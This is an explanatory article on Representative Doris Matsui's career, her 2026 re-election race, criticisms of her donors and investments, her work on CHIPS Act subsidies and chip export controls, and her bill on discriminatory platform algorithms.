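# Doris Matsui on semiconductors, chip policy and AI legislation

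## Matsui's career and her powers in Congress

Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, California, has served in the US House of Representatives since 2005. She sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles telecommunications, energy, health and consumer protection, and therefore many of the House's technology bills. Her work on chips and artificial intelligence includes the CHIPS for America Act, a 2020 bill that proposed federal support for US chip making; a bill on discriminatory algorithms that she wrote with Senator Ed Markey; and her opposition to federal bans on state AI laws. Her party has been in the minority in the House since January 2023, which explains much of what she could and could not do.

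### Early life and career

Matsui was born on September 25, 1944, in Poston, Arizona, in one of the camps where the US government confined Japanese Americans during the Second World War. "My parents were uprooted and sent to internment camps even though they're citizens," she told voters in May 2026, as Abridged reported in *Democratic face-off for 7th Congressional District seat heats up* (2026).

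Matsui earned a degree from the University of California, Berkeley in 1966. According to LegiList's *Doris O. Matsui*, a short legislative biography, she joined Bill Clinton's presidential transition staff in 1992, then worked in the White House from 1993 to 1998 as a deputy assistant in the Office of Public Liaison, which handles the president's contacts with outside groups such as businesses, unions and civic organizations. She then worked as a lobbyist (a "professional advocate" in the biography). Her husband, Robert Matsui, had represented Sacramento in the House for more than 25 years when he died. She won the 2005 special election to fill his seat and has held it since.

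By 2026 Matsui was the fourth-ranking Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the Working Families Party's *Doris Matsui Research*, which her political opponents compiled for the 2026 campaign.

### Her posts and what they allow

Matsui's most important post is ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. Press releases on her office's *Innovation and Technology* page give her that title from June 2025 to March 2026. A release of July 24, 2025 names her as vice chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. The page also describes her as co-chair of the High Tech Caucus, but that passage is undated and the newest bill beside it is from 2017, so it is weaker evidence that she still holds the post.

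A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can hold briefings and issue statements, as the AI Caucus's Democrats did that July on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but unlike a subcommittee, it cannot amend or approve a bill. As the subcommittee's ranking member, Matsui makes an opening statement at each hearing, questions the witnesses, and helps choose those the minority invites. At a markup, where a committee debates and votes on the text of a bill, she can offer amendments.

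Matsui cannot set the agenda because the chair, who comes from the majority, decides which hearings take place and which bills reach a markup. The majority also has the votes to defeat any amendment it dislikes. For example, in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) for a July markup of 29 bills, Matsui backed two Republican-scheduled bills on the electricity costs of data centers, the Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act, and called them a starting point. She wanted a much wider law that would also cover clean power, water supplies, the choice of sites and openness with the towns where companies build, but she could only say that she hoped the committee would work on one.

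Any member may also write letters, though the recipients don't have to act on them. The members who lead a letter organize it and recruit colleagues, while the others only sign. In December 2025 Matsui and five other members of Congress urged the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, to look closely at the television company Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, another television company. An FCC bureau approved the merger anyway in March 2026, and she put out a statement. Her letters against the moratorium, the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, had a better chance of working because they went to congressional leaders who needed votes.

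### Some terms of lawmaking

A bill in the House has one sponsor, the member who introduces it. Other members can add their names in support as cosponsors. Some cosponsors may have helped write the bill and find votes in the other party, while others only signed it.

Congress usually funds a program in two steps. It passes an authorization, a law that permits the program and often caps its cost, and an appropriation, a law that provides the money the program needs to operate.

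Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can write it into a statute, and courts can also find it where a state law conflicts with a federal one.

Budget reconciliation is a procedure for bills on taxes and spending. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, while a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. But senators can strike provisions that have no more than an incidental effect on the budget.

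An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must be based on a power the president already has under the Constitution or a statute. An order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, or an agency to use whatever discretion it has over grants, but it cannot repeal a state law or spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

### The 2026 election

In California, the top two candidates in the June primary advance to the November ballot regardless of party, and in 2026 Matsui faced a fellow Democrat, Mai Vang, a 41-year-old teacher and Sacramento city councilmember. Vang campaigned on generational change, Medicare for All and tighter control of AI companies and data centers, while Matsui, who turned 82 before the November election, campaigned on her experience. Rodriguez reported in *Vang pulls ahead of incumbent Matsui in Congressional District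 7 primary race* (2026) that Vang had moved ahead of Matsui in the primary count by June 10.

The Associated Press called the race for Matsui on November 10, a week after election day, when she led Vang 53.3% to 46.7% with about 88% of the vote counted, according to Leathley (2026) in *Matsui defeats Vang to hold Sacramento-area seat in Congress*, an article for the local news site Abridged by PBS KVIE. Those figures are not certified. A day later, Leathley reported in *Vang to hold Matsui 'accountable' and keep 'options open' after lost race* (2026) that Matsui led by about 15,000 votes and that the political data analyst Paul Mitchell saw no viable path for Vang to close the gap. Vang's campaign acknowledged the call but declined to concede until officials had counted every vote, according to Gougherty (2026) in *Vang releases statement on AP projection of Matsui Victory*.

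It was still by far her closest race in two decades. Matsui raised $7.8 million and spent $6.1 million, while Vang raised $1.8 million and spent $1.4 million. Matsui had lent her campaign $1.4 million in April.

The national result matters more for Matsui's work in Congress than her own margin. Democrats won majorities in both houses, so they will hold the committee chairs from January 2027. A ranking member often becomes chair when her party takes the House, but the party's members have to choose her, and no decision on the Communications and Technology Subcommittee was public in early December 2026. As chair, Matsui would pick the hearings and decide which bills the subcommittee takes up. To become law, those bills would still have to pass the full committee and both chambers, and would need either President Trump's assent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

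### Criticism of her donors and investments

Vang made Matsui's money a main theme of the campaign. *Generational divide marks Matsui and Vang race* (Leathley, 2026) describes an August 27 debate where Vang pressed Matsui on donations and investments in front of about 200 people. Three of the charges concern chips and AI, and official filings support some much more strongly than others.

Mai Vang's campaign (2026) said Matsui had taken "hundreds of thousands of dollars" from the political action committees of technology and utility companies that profit from data centers. A political action committee, or PAC, pools contributions and passes them to candidates. A company may not give to a federal candidate from its own treasury, but its PAC may give up to $5,000 each for the primary and general elections.

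Matsui relies on PACs for most of her campaign contributions. Her committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission, Matsui for Congress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that PACs gave $474,500 of the $747,571 it received in contributions for the election cycle up to the end of 2025, or 63%. The public radio station CapRadio reported that the share was about 70% in the 2024 cycle, with only around 2% coming from donors who gave under $200.

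It is harder to say how much of this money came from technology companies. Abridged found that the PACs of the cable companies Spectrum and Cox and the networking equipment maker Cisco each gave $10,000, the legal maximum. But the same list of top donors includes a public employees' union, Nancy Pelosi's PAC, a sugar company and several medical groups. The Working Families Party counts the PAC totals as corporate money, although they include money from unions and other politicians. Its paper also cites small individual gifts from people in the chip industry: $3,500 from Irwin Jacobs, a co-founder of the chip designer Qualcomm, and $1,000 from a lobbyist at the chip company MediaTek. The filings confirm the charge that Matsui depends on PACs, and they show that she received some technology money, but the totals alone do not establish that she received "hundreds of thousands" from technology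 and utility companies.

Matsui's campaign replied that Vang had herself accepted tens of thousands of dollars in corporate donations when she ran for the city council. CapRadio found that committees had given $54,000 to Vang's 2024 council race, including $8,000 from casino groups and $400 from the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. It also found that outside groups had spent $445,551 on Vang's behalf in the 2026 race, about a third of it from the Working Families Party's PAC. When a constituent asked Matsui in 2025 about money from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, she said that it did not matter who gave to her and that she did not look at that.

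The charge about stocks is the weakest. Vang's campaign said that Matsui had traded $38 million in stocks while in Congress, and a PAC that supported Vang sent voters a mailer with nearly the same number. The figure came from Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks politicians' trades and counted 45 of them, worth $37.92 million. Gougherty checked the claim in *Pro Vang PAC* (2026) and found that most of the trades appeared to be purchases of US Treasuries, which are loans to the federal government, although the website had labeled all 45 as information technology.

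The House's official records support this. Matsui reported six purchases in the *Periodic Transaction Report* (2024) that she signed that January, and six more in the *Periodic Transaction Report* (2024) that she signed in May. All twelve were Treasury notes owned by her husband. Eleven were worth over $1 million each, so these two filings alone account for at least $11.5 million of the supposed stock trading. Matsui signed both within 30 days of the purchases and certified that she had disclosed everything the law requires. Gougherty identified two investments in particular companies, neither of which makes chips or AI systems. They were about $1 million in Intrinsic Exchange Group, which works on financial products tied to natural assets, and between $500,000 and $1 million in Nu Holdings, which owns a Brazilian digital bank.

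Vang's campaign also said that Matsui "stands to make millions" from data centers because her husband started a utility company that builds them. Her husband, Roger Sant, did co-found AES, but it is a power company. EQT (2026), an investment firm that has agreed to buy AES with other investors, describes the company's business as regulated electric utilities, clean energy and infrastructure in Latin America. Such a company can profit when data centers need more electricity, but that is a looser connection than building them.

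The takeover gives the charge some substance. In March 2026 the buyers agreed to pay $15 a share, 40.3% above the average price in the 30 days before news of a possible sale came out in July 2025. Anyone who still holds AES shares stands to gain. The Working Families Party says much of Sant's wealth remains in the company but gives no figure for his holding, so the "millions" are a guess.

The overlap with Matsui's committee work is better documented. The sale needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which Energy and Commerce oversees, and Matsui sits on the Energy Subcommittee. AES spent $560,000 lobbying on federal policy in 2025 and $450,000 in the first half of 2026, according to disclosures cited in the party's paper. AES's PAC has given Matsui's campaigns $15,500 since 2021, and Sant has given $47,300 since 2005. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense,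 because her committee's decisions can affect a company that her husband founded and whose PAC gives to her campaigns. None of these records shows her doing anything for AES.

Matsui and Vang disagreed about how to address the problems caused by data centers. Vang wanted to halt all new construction until safeguards were in place, a position that Food & Water Action's *National Environmental Groups Endorse Mai Vang for Congress* (2026) listed among the reasons for backing her. Matsui told her committee in July that technology companies were making money "hand-over-fist" and should pay for the upgrades to the grid and the water supply that their data centers require. She said this during a hard campaign, and it carried no political risk for her while Republicans controlled the committee. Her proposal also addresses the complaint about technology donors better than the one about AES, since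 it would charge the companies that buy the power without restricting what utilities earn by selling it.

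## Chip subsidies, tax credits and export controls

The United States designs many of the world's chips but makes relatively few of them. Its share of global chipmaking capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Over the same period, Taiwan and South Korea gained many of the new chip factories, or fabs. Since 2020, Matsui has worked with Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, to bring some of that production back with public money.

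### The 2020 bill

McCaul introduced the CHIPS for America Act in the House as H.R. 7178 on June 11, 2020, with Matsui as the lead Democratic cosponsor. ProPublica's *H.R.7178* (2020) lists 29 cosponsors, 15 Democrats and 14 Republicans. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced the Senate version a day earlier.

The main incentive was an investment tax credit worth 40% of the cost of a fab or its equipment through 2024, 30% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, before it phased out in 2027. The credit was refundable, so the Treasury would pay a company any part of the credit that exceeded its tax bill. A company that spent $1 billion on a fab in 2023 would have received $400 million even if it owed no tax that year.

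The bill also offered $10 billion to match what states and cities gave companies to build fabs. A trust fund of $750 million over ten years would have paid for joint work with allied governments on secure supply chains, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors*.

Research would have received about $15 billion, according to *Lawmakers Propose Multibillion Dollar Semiconductor R&D Push* (Peterson, 2020). The largest item was $5 billion for an institute on advanced packaging, the step that encloses a finished chip and connects it to a device. A new National Semiconductor Technology Center would have received $3 billion to develop and prototype chips with industry. The rest would have gone to the National Science Foundation ($3 billion), the Department of Energy ($2 billion) and a Pentagon electronics program ($2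 billion).

McCaul presented the bill as an answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Matsui did not mention China in her statement that day. She talked about phones, medical devices and quantum computing, and wanted the country to lead "from research and development all the way to the assembly line". But in December 2023, she and McCaul said in their *Matsui, McCaul Statement on First CHIPS Act Preliminary Memorandum of Terms* (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2023) that they had introduced the bill to deal with "an urgent national security threat".

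The House sent H.R. 7178 to six committees and took no further action on it.

### How the program got its money

Congress passes a defense act every year, so members often attach other bills to it. Matsui and McCaul got an amendment based on their bill into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. Section 9902 of that act allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that build or modernize fabs in the United States. But the act only authorized this aid and didn't fund it, and Congress left out the tax credit.

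On April 13, 2021, Matsui and McCaul led a letter asking President Biden to secure the funding. Forty other House members signed it, from Liz Cheney and Elise Stefanik on the right to Ro Khanna on the left, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul and Matsui lead effort to urge Biden Administration to strengthen funding* (2021). It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because Cornyn and a group of other senators had made the same request a day earlier and the funding came 16 months later.

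In March 2022, Matsui and McCaul tried to restore the tax credit with a separate bill, the Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors (FABS) Act. It offered companies a credit worth 25% of their investment in fabs and fab equipment. It also offered 25% of their spending on research and design for new chips (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, *Matsui, McCaul, Bipartisan Members, Introduce Bill to Boost Domestic Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2022). The research and design credit matters a good deal in California, where many companies design chips that other companies make in Asia.

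The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on August 9, 2022, appropriated $39 billion for the section 9902 program, of which up to $6 billion could go to loans and loan guarantees. It also created a 25% tax credit for fabs and for factories that make chipmaking equipment, but not for chip design. Matsui voted for the act, which passed the House by 243 votes to 187.

Matsui and McCaul often call the 2020 bill "the original CHIPS Act". The name fairly describes the program's origin, but the 2022 law relied less on tax relief. Its tax credit was 25% instead of 40%, and its fund for direct support was almost four times the $10 billion the earlier bill set aside to match state and local incentives.

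### What the money has paid for

A company that wants an award first signs a preliminary agreement with the Commerce Department. The department then examines the project, negotiates a final contract, and pays in stages as the company completes agreed milestones. The department signed its first preliminary agreement in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed.

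The Congressional Research Service found that by the end of January 2025 the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of them. About 59% of the award money was for the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in phones and AI systems, and 20% for advanced memory chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC received the largest package, worth up to $11.6 billion, for its fabs in Arizona.

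Many of these fabs are years from completion, and the last milestones fall in 2033. Several companies have pushed their dates back, for different reasons:

- Samsung delayed full production at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025, and trade media linked the delay to the wait for federal money.
- TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab by a year because it could not find enough workers to install the equipment.
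- Micron moved the opening of its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to late 2030. County officials blamed shortages of labor and supplies.
- Intel put off its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and cited market demand.

Demand can also speed up a fab's schedule. In December 2025, media reported that TSMC had moved the start of production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027, and a company executive attributed the change to customer demand for AI chips. A subsidy can lower the cost of a fab, but the fab still needs trained workers and buyers.

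### Changes under the Trump administration

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to abolish the program and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. Congress instead used the July 2025 budget law to raise the tax credit from 25% to 35% for fabs whose construction begins by the end of 2026.

Matsui and every other House Democrat voted against that law, which made the largest increase in chip support since 2022. Her vote does not necessarily mean she opposed the higher credit, because the credit was a small part of a very large package of tax and spending changes, which had also contained the moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it.

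Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted better terms on the direct awards. In June 2025 he told senators that federal money should make up "4% or less" of a project's value. Only two of the 40 projects had awards of 5% or less at the time. TSMC and Micron have since got below 4% by promising to invest more, even though Micron's award rose by $275 million. No company had publicly given up any of its award by July 2026.

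Bosch's plant in Roseville, near Sacramento, is a useful test of the 4% figure. The German company bought an existing chip factory there in 2023 and is installing a line for silicon carbide chips, which control power in electric vehicles. The Commerce Department finalized a $225 million award on July 13, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Statement on Finalization of $225 Million Federal Investment* (2026). Bosch is investing more than $2 billion in total, so the award covers about 11% of the cost. At 4%, Bosch would have received about $80 million, which is $145 million less.

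The final award matched the amount the department had offered in the December 2024 preliminary agreement, so Lutnick's preference was evidently not a fixed rule. But Bosch waited 19 months for the final contract. Matsui said that "days like today are exactly what we had in mind" when she helped write the 2020 bill.

For many fabs, the tax credit is worth more than the direct award. A 35% credit on $2 billion of eligible costs is $700 million, about three times Bosch's direct award.

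The administration changed Intel's award much more drastically. In August 2025 it agreed to release $8.9 billion to the company in return for a 9.9% stake. About $5.7 billion of this came from Intel's award for commercial fabs, and the rest from a program to supply the military with secure chips. Taxpayers can now profit if Intel's shares rise. But the deal also freed Intel from the milestones in its commercial award, which were the government's main way to make sure Intel built the fabs.

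The Biden administration set up a nonprofit called Natcast to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the research body that Matsui and McCaul had proposed in 2020. In a letter to Natcast's chief executive, Lutnick (2025) declared that the government had established the nonprofit illegally and that its funding agreement was void. He took back up to $7.4 billion. The Justice Department had concluded that only Congress could create a corporation to act as a government agency, although it had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was lawful.

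The Commerce Department still intends to spend the money on chip research. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department now invites proposals directly from applicants and wants a financial return on what it funds. Former officials told Zhang they expected this to favor products close to market over the long-term research that Natcast existed to support. The department also canceled three planned research facilities, including a chip design center in California.

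In April 2024, Matsui signed but did not lead a letter urging the Commerce Department to put Natcast's headquarters in California (Padilla, Lofgren and colleagues, 2024). She does not appear to have commented publicly on the cancellation, though it affected what she had asked for.

Matsui was also not prominent when her own committee, Energy and Commerce, took up the subject. One of its subcommittees held a hearing on chips and AI on April 15, 2026, at which Democrats attacked the administration's cuts. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026) quoted Kathy Castor, Yvette Clarke and Darren Soto and did not mention Matsui. Jason Oxman, who heads a technology trade association, warned at the hearing that it would be "a disaster for manufacturers" if the tax credit expired at the end of the year.

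### The STAR Act

The Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) Act would extend the expiring factory credit for ten years and create a credit for spending on chip design, filling a gap in the 2022 law. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, first introduced it as H.R. 9183 and reintroduced it in January 2025 as H.R. 802. Matsui's office says that she "leads" the bill, but US Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research Act of 2025* (2025) lists Moore as the sponsor and Matsui as one of 13 original cosponsors. She probably did more than sign, since she was among the six members whom Moore's office listed first in its announcement.

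The proposed design credit is 25%, according to *Congressman Blake Moore Reintroduces Legislation to Bolster American Semiconductor R&D* (Office of Rep. Blake Moore, 2025), so a company with $100 million of eligible design costs would save $25 million. About five months after that announcement, Congress raised the factory credit to 35%. The same rate for design would save the company $35 million, but the sponsors have advertised only 25%.

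Matsui argued that the bill would create well-paid design jobs that are "vital for the California economy". The House referred it to the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Matsui is not a member, so she can do little to advance the bill herself. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and by then the factory credit will have closed to new projects.

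### Would companies have built the fabs anyway?

The usual objection to chip subsidies is that they may pay companies for fabs they would have built anyway. The timing of some announcements supports this. Samsung announced its Texas fab in November 2021, nine months before the CHIPS and Science Act became law, and GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in New York in July 2021. Demand for AI chips strengthens the objection because it gives companies a reason to expand regardless of federal policy. Trump has argued that tariffs on imported chips would bring fabs to the country without grants.

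The reply is that companies announced these projects because they expected the subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that US chip companies began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the 2022 law. Companies' later decisions also fit this explanation. Local media reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for Congress to act before submitting construction plans, and TSMC named uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab.

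This is decent evidence that the subsidies affected when companies built, but weaker evidence that the fabs would not exist without them, partly because a company waiting for a grant has an incentive to say it needs one. Matsui and McCaul wanted production in the United States, not more production worldwide, so a subsidy can achieve its purpose even if the company would otherwise have built the same fab in Taiwan.

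The objection applies more strongly to the tax credit than to the awards. The Commerce Department can refuse an award, or negotiate its size and tie it to milestones, but any company that meets the legal conditions can claim the credit. The 2025 increase is the hardest part to defend against this objection, because a company that had already committed to building a fab when the credit was 25% could now collect 35%.

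### AI chip sales to China

Subsidies are meant to increase the supply of chips at home, while export controls limit who can buy them abroad. The Commerce Department decides case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chip and similar chips to China. This policy does not cover Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips.

Congress may soon tighten these rules. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 3, 2026, the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to add three bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track advanced chips they ship abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

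Matsui has a thin record on these policies, with one relevant vote on the House floor. On January 12, 2026, she voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which passed 369 to 22 (Congressional Record, 2026). Export controls apply when a chip leaves the country, but a Chinese company can also rent computing time on chips in a data center elsewhere. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of remote use (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

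She also cosponsors the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The bill would reward people who report export control violations to the Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr. (2025) did not name her as a cosponsor when the New Jersey Republican announced the bill, so she seems to have joined later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed its own version in May.

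US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) does not list Matsui as an original cosponsor. She had no vote when the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 because she is not a member of the committee.

She also does not appear to have joined the main Democratic protest against the H200 sales. In January 2026 Gabe Amo and Gregory Meeks, two Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick that the sales would erode the American lead in AI and that the government's planned 25% share of the revenue was probably illegal. The Office of Rep. Gabe Amo's *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists only those two as authors.

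The vote and the cosponsorship show that Matsui wants the government to enforce export controls and close a gap in them, but not how strict she thinks the controls should be. A member could support both bills and still think Nvidia should be free to sell the H200 to China. Matsui does not appear to have said publicly whether it should.

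## Rules for algorithms and personal data

Matsui has been far more specific about how companies may use algorithms than about who may buy AI chips. Her main proposal, the *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (H.R. 3611; U.S. Congress, 2021), would bar online platforms from using personal data in discriminatory ways and make them explain how their systems decide what people see. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 1896.

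### What the bill covers

The bill defines an online platform as a commercial website, app or online service that provides a community forum for user-generated content. This definition covers Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. It doesn't cover a bank that screens loan applications with its own software or a company that sells résumé-screening tools to employers, unless they also run such a forum.

The bill defines an algorithmic process as a computation that uses personal information or other data to determine what a platform shows users, what it recommends to them or withholds from them, and in what order. This includes ranking posts, suggesting groups and delivering advertisements.

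Matsui's office said in its announcement of the bill, *Matsui, Markey Introduce Legislation to Combat Harmful Algorithms* (2021), that companies in higher education, employment screening, finance and health care also use discriminatory automated systems. But the bill's definition of a platform leaves out most of those companies, for which the bill provides only a government study.

### A housing advertisement under the bill

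Suppose a landlord pays a social network to advertise apartments in Sacramento. The landlord doesn't mention race, but the network's software predicts who will click on the ad and ends up showing it to very few Black users.

The bill would bar the network from processing personal information in a way that discriminates in housing advertising or "otherwise makes the opportunity unavailable" on the basis of race. The same ban would cover jobs, credit, insurance, health care and education. The bill would also ban using personal data to discriminate in access to businesses open to the public, including online shops, or to deceive or intimidate voters.

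A Black user who never saw the ad could sue. The bill does not specify whether she would have to prove that the network meant to exclude her, but its wording closely follows the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court relied on similar words in 2015 when it held that people can sue under that act over discriminatory effects, even without discriminatory intent.

The bill's list of protected traits omits age, although Matsui's announcement included it. A platform that hid job ads from people over 50 would not break this ban, though it might break existing law on age discrimination.

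The user's practical problem is that she doesn't know about an ad she never saw. The bill has several disclosure rules that could help, some more than others:

- **Notices to users.** The network would have to explain in plain language which personal information it collects for each type of algorithmic process, how it gets the information, and how it ranks or weighs it. She might learn that her location and browsing history affect which housing ads she sees, but not that she missed this one.
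- **Records for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** The network would have to keep a record for five years of how it built, trained and tested the system. Because the system affects housing, the record must include an assessment of whether it produces different outcomes by race and other traits. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, could ask for the record at any time and extend the period by up to three years for companies likely to break the rules again.
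- **An advertising library.** Anyone could search the network's ads for two years after they ran, and see who paid, how much they paid and which targeting criteria they chose. The library would expose a landlord who excluded certain ZIP codes. It would also include whatever data the network gave the landlord about the audience, but if that data had no racial breakdown, the library wouldn't reveal the disparity in this example.
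- **Content moderation reports.** At least once a year the network would publish how many posts it removed, labeled or restricted, for what reasons, and how many decisions it reversed on appeal. These reports would do little for the user here, because the network never removed the ad.

A senior executive would have to certify under oath that the notices, reports and library were accurate. The bill would also require the network to let users take their data to another platform.

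The assessment matters mainly because the bill uses it in its safety and effectiveness standard. If the assessment finds a racial disparity, the network may use the system only if a compelling, non-discriminatory interest justifies the disparity and no less discriminatory method would serve that interest. A higher click rate would probably not justify it. The system counts as "effective" if the company it comes from took reasonable steps to make sure it could do its job, which is a much easier test to meet.

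The network would need to know or estimate its users' race to make this assessment, and the bill does not specify how. The bill protects good-faith internal testing for discrimination. It also lets platforms direct fair offers to underrepresented groups, so the network could show the apartments to more Black users to correct the imbalance.

Finally, a task force of 13 federal agencies, led by the FTC and the Justice Department, would study the use of personal data to discriminate, including by withholding housing ads. It would have to report to Congress within 180 days and every two years after that.

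### Who could enforce it

| Who could sue | Over what | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Any violation | Orders and civil penalties |
| State attorneys general | Any violation that harms their residents, unless the FTC is already suing the company over it | Orders, damages, penalties and restitution |
| Justice Department | The bans, the safety and effectiveness standard, and protections for whistleblowers | Orders, damages, penalties and restitution |
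| Individuals | Discrimination in opportunities or access to businesses, and interference with voting | $2,500 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees |

Individuals could not sue over a missing notice or an unsafe algorithm. But the bill would cancel any agreement users had made in advance to go to arbitration or not to sue as a group. If 100,000 people won $2,500 each over the apartment ad, the network would owe $250 million.

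The bill would appropriate money for the task force but none for the FTC's extra enforcement work. Carmen Scurato of Free Press Action, an advocacy group that supported the bill, acknowledged in an interview that the agency would need more resources (Hendrix, 2021, *Evaluating the Algorithmic Justice & Online Transparency Act*).

### The case for and against

Civil rights groups argued that discrimination had moved online and that the law needed to address it there. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the bill to the 1960s laws against segregation and redlining, the refusal of services such as loans to residents of Black neighborhoods. The committee also wrote in its summary that the bill requires a review of AI systems before companies deploy them. This overstates the bill, which requires a record of how a company tested its system but sets no deadline for the tests.

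Digital rights and consumer groups put more weight on disclosure. In statements collected by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2021), James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that companies test other products before selling them but never assess algorithms for safety. Sara Collins of Public Knowledge praised individuals' right to sue, so enforcement would not depend only on government agencies.

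Industry groups do not appear to have published a detailed case against the bill, perhaps because it never came close to passing. Scurato had seen no industry response a week after the bill's introduction. But companies and courts have raised several objections to similar rules, and those objections would also apply to this bill.

One objection is that the disclosures in Matsui's bill would compel companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Matsui's bill mostly asks for counts of removals, appeals and government demands, which are closer to plain facts, but companies would also have to sort the counts by category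 and describe their moderation practices in full. The moderation reports are therefore the most legally vulnerable part of the bill, though striking them down would barely affect its protection against discriminatory ads.

Compliance would also cost money. The bill exempts small businesses from the disparity assessment, the moderation reports and the advertising library. To qualify, a company must have annual revenue under $25 million, fewer than 50 workers, and data from fewer than 100,000 people, households or devices, and it must earn no more than half its revenue from transferring personal information. A small local website with a comment section could easily exceed the device limit. European Union law already requires the largest platforms to publish moderation reports and keep advertising libraries, so the new burden would be heavier for medium-sized companies.

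The objection that the bill duplicates civil rights law is strongest for housing. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination under the Fair Housing Act over how it targeted and delivered housing ads. The company, by then called Meta, settled with the Justice Department in 2022 and agreed to change its delivery system. Existing law could therefore already apply to a case almost exactly like that of the Sacramento apartments.

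But the government took three years to get that settlement, and Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. The bill's ban on discrimination adds fairly little in housing. The records it requires and its damages for individuals add a good deal, because they would make violations easier to find and more expensive.

### What happened to the bill

Matsui introduced H.R. 3611 on May 28, 2021, and it gained 11 cosponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB3611* (2021) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce three days after its introduction. The bill was on the agenda of a December 2021 hearing on technology companies, according to the Benton Institute's *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, but it never reached a markup, even though Democrats controlled the House.

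Matsui and Markey reintroduced the legislation on July 13, 2023. ProPublica's *H.R.4624* (2023) lists 13 cosponsors for the new House bill, again all Democrats. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Elizabeth Warren supported Markey's version, S. 2325. This time the House bill went to the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, where Matsui was the ranking member, but Republicans now set the agenda and the bill went no further.

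Matsui does not appear to have reintroduced the bill in the 2025–2026 Congress. Markey has since turned to a broader proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which he and other Democrats reintroduced in December 2025. According to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025), the act would protect people whenever algorithms process their data for important life decisions. It would therefore apply more widely than the Matsui bill, which covers only platforms with user forums.

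### The 2022 privacy bill

The bipartisan *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (H.R. 8152) came much closer to putting similar rules into law. It would have limited companies to the personal data they needed, let people correct or delete their data, and banned discriminatory uses of it.

The bill also required algorithmic impact assessments, which are written studies of the harm a company's automated system may do and how the company limits that harm. This duty applied to companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on more than five million people, or sensitive data on more than 200,000, if their algorithms posed a serious risk of harm. Two years after the bill became law, and every year after that, such a company would have had to:

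1. describe the algorithm's purpose, design, training data and outputs;
2. explain why it needed the algorithm for that purpose;
3. set out how it limited harm to children, discrimination by race, sex and other traits, and harm in areas such as housing, jobs and credit;
4. send the assessment to the FTC.

Companies that built algorithms for important decisions would also have had to evaluate their design before using them. Matsui's own bill is weaker in that a platform could keep its assessment in its files until the FTC asked for it, but stricter in that an unjustified disparity in the assessment would be enough to make the algorithm illegal.

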